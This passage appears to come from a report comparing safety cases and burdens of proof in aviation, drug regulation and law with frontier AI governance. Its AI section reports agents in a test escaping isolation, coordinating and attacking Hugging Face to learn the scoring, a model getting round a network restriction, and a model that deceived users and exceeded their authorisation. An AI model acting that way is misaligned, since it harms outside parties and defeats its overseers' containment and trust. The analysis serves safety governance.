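The remaining evidence is mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree. Haddon-Cave, who had seen one of the worst examples, still called safety cases "invaluable". Nancy Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on the subject offered opinions or instructions, with no data on whether safety cases work.

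This matters for AI because the argument for using safety cases there relies on their history in other industries. Feakins and colleagues set out the argument that safety-critical industries use safety cases and techniques from those industries can transfer to frontier AI, so AI developers should use safety cases too. They point out that this argument fails if developers adopt the name without the techniques. Another weakness, which they don't pursue, is that wide use shows only that regulators and engineers find the method worthwhile.

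### From design to decommissioning

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow engineering techniques, such as starting the safety case early. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system, and maintain it until they take the system out of service. They first identify hazards (potential sources of harm). They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and record the remaining risk for a named person to accept or reject. Starting early matters because removing a hazard from a drawing costs less than removing it from a finished machine. When work on the Nimrod's safety case began in 2001, the hot duct had been in the aircraft for about 32 years.

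The working record is the hazard log, which lists each hazard, the measures against it and the work that remains. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish evaluations and system cards. But a system card describes a model at its release, and a hazard log has to be kept up to date after that. The Nimrod case also shows that a log doesn't protect people if nothing has to stop while an entry is marked "Open".

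Engineers also need to know when an assumption in the case has stopped being true. The safety standard UL 4600, written for self-driving vehicles, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, each with a threshold. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim it supports is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. For M, the model in the running example, a developer that had also added filters might choose these:

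| Assumption in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold for reopening the case |
|---|---|---|
| New public tools raise M's score on the proxy tasks by at most 5 points | Monthly retest with the best tools available | A gain of more than 5 points |
| The model in use is the one the developer tested | Daily comparison of the two sets of weights | Any difference |
| The filters check every request | Requests checked as a share of requests answered, for each platform | Below 99.9 percent |

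The third indicator would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in biological filtering on the first day, if the number of requests answered had come from a separate system. The filter's own log could not have supplied that number, because the setting that turned off the filter also turned off its logging.

Indicators are least useful for the most serious risks. A car maker can track how often its vehicles brake late and act before anyone dies. For biological attacks, an AI developer needs a measure that changes well before any harm occurs, because a count of confirmed attacks would come too late.

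### The complaint about tests at release

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI have mostly ignored this practice. In their account, a developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing dangerous and argues from the tests that it is safe to release. They contrast this with aircraft, which they say are safe because of decisions designers made over the years before testing. Engineers also test engines by firing birds into them, but they don't call an aircraft safe on the grounds that it didn't crash during testing.

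They propose that AI developers record the same kind of decisions, such as removing material about weapons from the training data or rejecting a design whose reasoning people couldn't read. Their GSN case study covers two hazardous events: a model that deceives its developers and a model that can help with weapons. It groups the measures against each event by whether they apply during development, at deployment or after deployment.

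They are right about the emphasis of the early work. Clymer and colleagues wrote that they focused on deployment decisions, and the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues rests mainly on test results. But the comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks. An aircraft designer can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear before anyone builds it. A developer that filters its training data doesn't know how much dangerous ability the model will have until it tests the model. An AI safety case therefore has to rely more on testing than an aircraft safety case does, however early work on it begins.

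Their worked example of reducing risk has the same problem. The developer trains the model on human preferences, adds a second kind of training to catch what the first misses, and accepts the remaining risk, but nobody could say how large that risk is without tests.

An earlier proposal, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024), partly meets the complaint. It describes a system for updating a safety case as circumstances change. The system links claims to performance indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold, software identifies the parts of the argument that depend on it, and people decide what to do. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the method on the cyber template. If a new tool made models much better at the template's exercises, for example, the developer could see which claims to recheck without rereading the whole document.

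Cârlan and colleagues give a less favourable account of other sectors than Feakins and colleagues do. They write that developers there typically produce safety cases before deployment and do not update them often, because updating by hand is slow and costly. The Nimrod and railway cases suggest that this account is more accurate, and that in engineering too, the rule that a safety case be kept up throughout a system's life is often only an aspiration. Automation makes the rule easier to follow. But software can monitor only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the first argument right still matters most.

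### An accident during testing

The strongest support for the complaint came in July 2026, four months after Feakins and colleagues published it, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

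A safety case based on tests at release could not have covered this harm, because it happened during a test. That test was meant to provide evidence of safety, but it was hazardous and needed its own safety argument.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well, often while using tools and running code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. On 20 September, another model in training got round a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

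### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

During that halt, on 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, management of the run, and incident investigation.

The technical part requires the developer to train the model in a way that doesn't reward misbehaviour, contain it so that it can't reach outside systems, and monitor it closely enough to stop a run in time. According to the Indian Express, these requirements include reviewing training data by hand as well as automatically, tracking whether models recognise tests, and keeping records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

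The rules for managing a run address several of the faults in the Nimrod case. According to 卜's article for a Chinese business news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone other than the safety case's author must look for holes in the case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run the flaw affects.

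The dissenting report directly addresses the problem of assuming the conclusion, and the rule about pausing gives consequences to leaving a hazard open, which H73 never had. The vetoes are less certain to work, because the people who hold them may each assume that another has read the document, as the ministry and QinetiQ did, and all of them work for a company that wants the run to go ahead.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning. It leaves out the earlier stage in which a model learns from text, where Feakins and colleagues would want a developer to decide what text about weapons to include. It also leaves out use inside the company and release to the public.

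Another gap concerns near misses. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi objects that a model's attempt to do something forbidden doesn't appear to count as an incident if a safeguard stops it. The ruptured duct on the other Nimrod supports his view that the attempt should count. It was the clearest warning anyone had, but an organisation that records only disasters would not have recorded it. thezvi also distrusts listing the remaining risks one by one, and doubts that the full set of guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

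OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so evidence about its predecessors may not apply to it.

That is a fair account of the difficulty, but OpenAI would require only documentation, which would ideally be good enough to count as a safety case. A company could therefore say openly that its documentation falls short of that ideal and still continue the run.

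### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026 OpenAI published a broader account that fills part of the gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases since July, and that they require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company concedes that this slows its releases. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that every research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

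If each stage has its own review and its own argument, nobody may examine how the stages affect one another. Feakins and colleagues raised this risk about AISI's idea of a distinct safety case for early training. At OpenAI, for example, one premise during research is that the model has no access to the live internet. Once staff start using the model, it can reach much of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so the premise becomes false by design. The second review therefore has to replace that premise with evidence about how the model behaves when it does have access, rather than carry over the first review's conclusion.

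OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes act on a bad result. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. The cancellation is better evidence of this willingness than a written procedure, but OpenAI gave up fairly little, since the previous version was less than a month old and it hoped to train the same underlying model further.

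A company's culture heavily influences how it makes decisions when stopping is expensive. Feakins and colleagues think arguments about an organisation's culture matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand, and they criticise AISI researchers for implying that such arguments matter only for less capable systems.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and made a similar point in October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that the problem is a culture of hurrying from one launch to the next, which new rules alone won't fix. Haddon-Cave traced the loss of XV230 to comparable pressure. While BAE and the ministry were preparing the Nimrod's safety case, the defence organisation responsible for supporting the aircraft was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years.

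## Medicine: proving that a product does not do too much harm

A drug company can't prove that its product never causes a heart attack, just as the developer of M can't prove that the model never helps a novice. Regulators therefore ask for evidence that any increase in harm is smaller than a stated limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied such a limit to diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020, after a dispute over the drug rosiglitazone.

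### The dispute over rosiglitazone

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 to lower blood sugar, which doctors expected to reduce the complications of diabetes. Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, but the trials before approval were not designed to measure the drug's effect on it.

The cardiologist Steven Nissen noticed that patients in several trials had more heart trouble on rosiglitazone than on placebo. In *How a New Understanding of Drug or Drug Class Pharmacology Often Drives Drug Development*, he recalls finding a website where the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had posted the results of all its trials. A legal settlement about a different drug required the company to post them. Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and reported in 2007 that rosiglitazone multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 1.43. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review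 of this class of drugs, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 1.03 to 1.98.

FDA staff disagreed about whether to withdraw rosiglitazone. *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) reports that the office that approves drugs thought the evidence too weak to justify withdrawal. The office that monitors drugs already on sale agreed that the risk was unproven, but argued that the possible harm was serious enough to withdraw the drug anyway. The FDA kept it on the market with a stronger warning.

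### Two limits on the risk ratio

The FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance for companies developing new treatments for type 2 diabetes. It concerns the risk ratio, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial. These invented results show how the limits work.

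| Cardiovascular events in the trial | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 (0.49 to 2.05) | More evidence needed before approval |
| 200 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) | Approval possible, with a further trial |
| 500 | 1.50 (1.26 to 1.79) | Meets the 1.8 limit, but the estimate itself is a warning |
| 1,341 | 1.15 (1.03 to 1.28) | Approval possible, generally with no further trial |

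The drug in the first row may be harmless, but its company has too little evidence to show it. The drug in the last row almost certainly raises the risk, but by an amount the FDA was prepared to accept if its benefits justified it. For cases like the third row, the agency added that an estimate of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even if the upper end were below 1.8.

A claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift has the same form, with the developer's equivalence margin in place of the FDA's limit. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, the interval for the ratio of completion rates reached 2.62, which is above even the FDA's looser limit.

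The number of events determines how narrow the interval is. With two groups of equal size and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√d. For a drug that has no effect on risk, a company that wants a 90 percent chance of meeting a limit L needs

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln L)² ≈ 42 / (ln L)²

This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. A trial of semaglutide, designed to meet the 1.8 limit before approval, was due to run until at least 122 events had occurred. The two limits let companies sell a drug after a moderately sized trial while they collected the remaining several hundred events.

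The limits were still a matter of judgement. According to FDA (2018), a background document for a later meeting, most of the outside advisers the FDA consulted in 2008 thought an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 was reasonable.

The FDA also limited companies' freedom to interpret their results after the fact. It asked them to write down their statistical methods beforehand, and to have independent experts classify each suspected heart attack or stroke without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Companies also had to include older and sicker patients, who are more likely to have such events, and give the agency the data it needed to verify the analysis.

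### What the trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None of the drugs raised the risk of the events that the limits covered, and some lowered it. The trials also provided far better evidence than the original applications because they recorded many more cardiovascular events: 1,222 rather than 40 for saxagliptin, 1,302 rather than 38 for liraglutide, and 621 rather than 18 for alogliptin.

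The trials also showed that a drug could meet both limits and still do other kinds of harm. Patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure more often than patients on placebo, and those on canagliflozin had more amputations. The FDA could not tell whether similar drugs lacked these effects or whether their trials had been too short to reveal them.

In 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. Most wanted to replace the two limits, and many preferred a single limit before approval, such as 1.5, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019).

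In March 2020 the agency withdrew the guidance, saying that the trials so far had shown no increased risk. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the draft that replaced it, sets no fixed limit on the risk ratio. It instead recommends that companies supply at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug, including 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, and do more if a specific concern arises.

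The new standard is easier to meet but leaves more uncertainty about cardiovascular risk. Suppose 1 percent of patients have an event each year and the control group is as large as the treated group. The trials would then produce about 80 events, and the upper end of the confidence interval for a harmless drug would typically be about 1.55, which would rule out a ratio of 1.8 but not 1.3.

Eight reassuring trials are a fair reason to expect less danger from similar drugs. They don't show that the old requirement was unnecessary, because it may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs. The requirement also had an unplanned benefit. RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes drugs* reports that two of the drugs gained approval for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

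### Reanalysis and public disagreement

GlaxoSmithKline's main defence of rosiglitazone was RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people that it had promised European regulators. Patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, and this could have influenced the events they reported. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, said the agency would have rejected the trial's design if it had seen it in advance. His dispute with a colleague, Ellis Unger, was partly about how far reviewers should analyse a company's data themselves, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010).

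In July 2010 the FDA presented the evidence on rosiglitazone to a public panel of 33 outside advisers. Twenty-one of them saw significant reason for concern that it carried a higher risk of heart disease than pioglitazone, a similar drug. Such votes don't bind the agency. That September it restricted rosiglitazone to patients who had received full information about the risk, while European regulators suspended sales. The FDA's commissioner said the decisions differed because the two agencies had different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest reply that the agencies also disagreed about the drug, since only the FDA thought its benefits would outweigh its risks for some patients.

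The FDA also made the company pay for the Duke Clinical Research Institute to re-examine RECORD. The Duke team searched the original records, found 2,911 suspected events and had doctors judge the plausible ones without knowing the patient's treatment (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013, *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*). They counted 184 deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes, compared with the original investigators' 131. The comparison between the drugs hardly changed, with a risk ratio of 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death.

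That result would meet the 1.3 limit. The ratio for heart attacks alone, the outcome in dispute, was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59), which would not. A company that could choose its outcome after seeing the data could therefore pick one that met the limit.

Reanalysis could not correct the flaws in the trial's design either. An FDA reviewer quoted by NEJM (2013) praised the Duke team's thoroughness but thought that RECORD could never settle the drug's cardiovascular risk. The agency lifted most restrictions in 2013 and the rest in 2015. Wallach and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, compared individual patients' records with the company's summaries. In 26 of 29 trials, the records contained more heart attacks. Their pooled analysis found a clear increase in heart failure, but the increase in heart attacks could still have been due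 to chance.

### Rofecoxib and an untested warrant

Both sides in the dispute over rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, accepted that two groups of patients had fared differently but disagreed about why. Merck, the manufacturer, had compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis published in 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems but more heart attacks, 20 against 4 in the full data. The published article counted only 17 of the 20 because it left out three that occurred after a cut-off date, but the FDA had the full figures.

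Merck argued that rofecoxib was harmless to the heart and that naproxen protected it, as aspirin does. The warrant was that a difference in heart attacks between two drugs is not evidence that one is harmful if the other is protective. That is sound in principle, but VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether naproxen was protective. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four of every five heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents.

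The test came from APPROVe, a trial that compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a risk ratio of 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Naproxen could not explain that difference, because the comparison group took a placebo, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004. Naproxen may still have protected some patients in VIGOR, but for four years, while millions of people took rofecoxib, Merck had treated a possible explanation as reassurance.

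The case helped persuade Congress to pass a 2007 law that lets the FDA require safety trials and label changes after approval. Before that, the agency had to negotiate for most of them. The FDA used this new power to require the follow-up trials for diabetes drugs.

### Safety cases in medicine

Regulators ask for an engineering-style safety case, with an explicit tree of claims, for some medical devices and software but not for most drugs. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and medicines into a patient's body. In guidance drafted in 2010 and finalized in 2014, the agency recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case linking each hazard to the measures against it and the evidence that those measures work. The FDA also asked for better testing at the same time, so the effect of the safety cases is as hard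 to isolate as it is for oil platforms.

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, gives similar duties to the hospital or other organisation that installs the software, because a safe program can become dangerous if staff use it in a way the manufacturer did not expect. This division of duties would suit AI models that other companies build into their products. But the manufacturer appoints its own safety officer, and, unlike with an oil platform, no regulator has to accept the safety case before the software goes on sale.

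Evidence on how well clinical safety cases work comes mostly from interviews and documents, not from counts of patients harmed. Elisa Liberati and colleagues (2024), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied British clinical teams who wrote safety cases for their own services. The teams found hazards they had overlooked, but they lacked the skills and time the work required. Even a hospital's board could not fix some of the hazards. Senior managers had to decide whether to spend money on a predicted danger or on one that had already hurt someone.

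### What carries over to AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), a study of the FDA by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends a similar system for general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to show that a model is safe before it could pass set approval points, and regulators would examine the critical evidence directly.

Much of the FDA's procedure for handling evidence would transfer easily to AI. A developer can register its margin and analysis before an uplift trial, have graders work without knowing who used the model, and give outsiders the full transcripts. The rosiglitazone reviews show why summaries of the transcripts would not be enough. Public advisory meetings are harder to adopt because details of a biological threat could help an attacker, but a panel could hear those details in private and publish its votes and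 reasons.

The timetable of drug trials doesn't transfer to AI. The saxagliptin trial followed patients for a median of 2.1 years, and a frontier model may have several successors in that time. Old trials of a drug remain relevant because its molecule stays the same. But in 2018 most of the FDA's advisers were unwilling to extend results even from one drug to another in the same class, because nobody knew how the drugs affected the heart. By that reasoning, a trial of one model is weak evidence about the next.

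Drug trials also don't have to allow for an adversary, whereas a single published jailbreak can make an AI system's measured rate of misuse out of date overnight.

The most serious difference is that companies testing diabetes drugs could count heart attacks, while AI developers can count only successes on proxy tasks. The developers are in roughly the same position as the FDA in 1999, when it judged rosiglitazone by its effect on blood sugar. The FDA could later order trials that measured the harm itself, but no regulator can do that for a biological attack.

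## Law: burdens of proof and disputed expertise

Courts regularly have to rule for one side when the evidence doesn't establish what happened. The law therefore has rules about who loses when doubt remains.

### Burdens and standards

The party with the burden of proof loses if its evidence isn't strong enough, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a standard English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some weightier decisions, such as confining someone to a psychiatric hospital. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

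Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that M, the model in the running example, gives novices no meaningful uplift. The table sets the two higher standards at 75 and 95 percent for illustration, since courts don't officially attach numbers to them.

| Who must prove what | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator: M gives meaningful uplift | More likely than not | Release |
| Developer: M gives no meaningful uplift | More likely than not | Release |
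| Developer: M gives no meaningful uplift | Clear and convincing (75%) | No release |
| Developer: M gives no meaningful uplift | Beyond reasonable doubt (95%) | No release |

When the standard is "more likely than not", moving the burden from the regulator to the developer matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin to favor either side. At higher standards, the burden decides many more cases. A rule that the developer bears the burden therefore means little until someone also sets the standard.

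The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. Let c be the probability that a model is safe, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one and B the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected loss of (1 − c)L, and withholding it has an expected loss of cB. Release is the better choice only if

c > L / (L + B)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, as in a civil case. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the threshold rises to 99 percent.

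Courts also use presumptions, which are rules for treating something as true until someone produces evidence against it. In American federal civil cases, a presumption normally requires the party it works against to produce evidence but doesn't change who has to persuade the court. The presumption behind a safety case is stronger, because the developer has to both produce the evidence and persuade the reviewer.

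Three other practices help courts find errors. Disclosure rules require parties to hand over relevant material, cross-examination lets each side question the other's witnesses, and written reasons let a higher court find faults in the reasoning.

### The benzene decision

Benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens explained why the Supreme Court struck down the new limit.

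OSHA had little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. In a study by Dow Chemical, 3 of 594 workers had died of leukaemia, where researchers expected 0.2, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 parts per million. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. OSHA presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless industry proved that it did. Industry had not, so OSHA chose the lowest limit it thought companies could feasibly meet.

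The court reached the opposite result on the same record by moving the burden of proof to OSHA. Stevens held that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers at significant risk, and show that this was more likely than not. OSHA had made no such finding. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the decision, four of the nine justices required a finding of significant risk, and only three of those four joined the passage about "more likely than not". A fifth voted against the new limit because, in his view, Congress had given too much of its own power to the agency.

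Stevens defined "significant" only loosely. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is far closer to the petrol example than to the water example. OSHA might therefore have won by adopting its opponents' estimate and calling the risk significant. But it had refused to rely on the estimate, and the court would consider only the findings OSHA had made.

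Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. Stevens replied that OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. That answer helps an agency that has some data about the size of a risk, but not one that has almost none.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) again set the limit at 1 part per million. OSHA had more data by then, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), so the later rule doesn't prove that the evidence of 1978 was sufficient. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, by researchers at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, estimated that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Some of the workers they counted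 were already exposed to more than the old limit allowed, so a stricter limit might not have prevented all of these deaths.

The burden of proof doesn't have to fall on the regulator. Stevens noted that Congress had deliberately required manufacturers to show that their products are safe for pesticides, but not for workplace chemicals. A regulator that had to prove that M's uplift was significant before acting would be in OSHA's position, with the added difficulty that the developer holds most of the evidence.

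### When an expert goes further than the data

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for checking that scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The court's summary, reproduced by LSU Law Center, lists the main considerations:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
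- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the relevant scientists widely accept it.

*The Age of Expert Testimony* (National Research Council, 2002) describes the criteria as "neither mandatory nor exclusive". A randomized uplift trial would do well on most of them, but the judgement that its exercises resemble the real task would do worse, because nobody knows how often specialists get that judgement wrong.

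Experts can draw too strong a conclusion even from sound studies. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer sued the makers of PCBs, chemicals he had handled at work. He was a smoker with a family history of cancer, and argued that PCBs had "promoted" the disease, according to LSU Law Center's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*. His experts relied partly on experiments with infant mice. Casebriefs, a site for law students, notes that no study had shown adult mice developing cancer after exposure to PCBs. The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* explains that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own assertion, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. In Toulmin's terms, the experts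 lacked an adequate warrant linking their data to their claim.

Since December 2023, an amended Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated more clearly that the side calling an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) shows that the rule, which used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods, now requires that the expert's *opinion* reflect a reliable application. This directs the judge's attention to conclusions that go further than a good method allows. The committee behind the amendment thought judges should already have been applying the rule this way, and Bloomberg Law's *Expert Evidence Rule Will Be Tool to Improve Scientific Testimony* describes its criticism of courts that had been too permissive.

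### From a benchmark score to uplift

Suppose an expert testifies that M would help novices make a weapon because it scored 90 percent on a set of virology questions. The score shows that M can answer those questions in that format. The expert would also have to show that novices know what to ask, notice wrong answers, can carry out the advice by hand, and do better with M than with the internet alone. High-scoring models gave no clear advantage in the laboratory trial of 153 novices, which is a good reason not to assume all this.

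*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* quotes a draft rule for forensic experts that describes what could close such a gap. The draft would have required experts to show that their method was accurate for its intended use, through studies "conducted under conditions appropriate to that use". The committee rejected the draft, but its test suits benchmarks well. Under that test, the expert on M would need evidence that scores on this benchmark had predicted novices' success in earlier trials.

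The developer faces the same test when it argues that a low score shows no uplift. This inference is a smaller step than the critic's, since a model that can't answer a question is unlikely to teach anyone the answer, but the developer still has to show that the questions matter for the real task and that the testers drew out M's full ability. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, its case may fail if a reviewer rejects this inference. It must still prove that case even if the reviewer rejects the critic's inference from a high score.

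A safety reviewer should be more reluctant than a judge to disregard weak evidence altogether. Judges exclude it partly because a jury may give it too much weight, but a reviewer with relevant expertise can give it little weight. In *Joiner*, Justice Stevens, dissenting in part, was persuaded that experts could legitimately weigh all the studies together. Several studies can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone, provided they don't share the same flaw.

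### A false warrant at trial

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had given the jury a figure of 1 in 8,543 for the chance of a cot death, the sudden unexplained death of a baby, in a family like hers. For two such deaths, the figure was

1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

This multiplication is valid only if the deaths are independent, and nobody had shown that they were. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever contributed to one death could contribute to the other. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of a first death by the chance of a second *given the first*. If the chance of a second death after a first were 1 in 200 (an invented figure), the chance of both would be about 1 in 1.7 million, more than forty times the probability the jury heard.

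The jury needed to compare two rare explanations, because mothers very rarely lose two babies to cot death and very rarely murder two babies. Even if the 1 in 73 million figure for two cot deaths had been correct, it would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. In *R v Clark*, Lord Justice Kay (2003) wrote that giving the jury this figure amounted to telling them they could be almost sure of murder without considering the other evidence. He also pointed out that an existing scheme to support parents after a cot death would have been largely pointless if a second death were so improbable.

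A defence expert, Professor Berry, objected to the multiplication at trial, but the defence didn't ask the judge to exclude the figure. The first appeal court recognised in 2000 that the jury should not have heard the figure in that form, but upheld the convictions because it thought the other evidence overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society publicly criticised the calculation in 2001, while Clark was still in prison.

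The convictions were finally overturned because of laboratory results that the prosecution's pathologist, Alan Williams, had not disclosed. They showed bacteria in several samples from the younger boy, Harry, including the fluid around his brain and spine. Williams had concluded that the bacteria didn't matter, and told neither side's lawyers nor the other experts about them. The jury asked whether there were blood tests for Harry. Williams's answers were accurate but left out the results, and the lawyers couldn't ask about them in cross-examination because they didn't know the results existed.

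At the second appeal in January 2003, one expert thought infection had probably killed Harry and another disagreed. The judges found both equally impressive and did not choose between them. They held that Clark's conviction for killing Harry was unsafe because the jury might have acquitted her if it had heard the first expert. Since Harry's death might have been natural, the conviction for killing his brother was unsafe too. Kay added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal if the parties had argued the point fully. Nobody can know how much the figure influenced the jury, because English juries don't give reasons.

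Kay summed up the approach of Williams, the pathologist, as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". A developer does the same if it leaves an odd test result out of a safety case because its own staff have explained it away. Williams seems to have acted in good faith, and Dyer reports in *Pathologist stands by his findings in Sally Clark case* that he still defended his findings before the General Medical Council. Reviewers therefore need access to the results a developer considers irrelevant, even when the developer is honest.

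### Remedies for partisan experts

Each side normally chooses and pays its own experts, and can keep looking until it finds one who supports its case. American federal judges may appoint their own experts but seldom do, although Justice Breyer encouraged the practice in *Joiner*.

A prominent exception came in the American lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to assess claims that implants caused diseases of the immune system. In 1998 they reported no good evidence for this, and a separate review by the Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion the next year. That agreement suggests the panel was right, but its work took about two years.

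Australian courts developed concurrent evidence, often called "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence together, and the judge, the lawyers and the other experts can all question them. This can show the judge exactly where the experts disagree. It is hard to establish whether it makes decisions more accurate, because the right answer in most lawsuits never becomes known.

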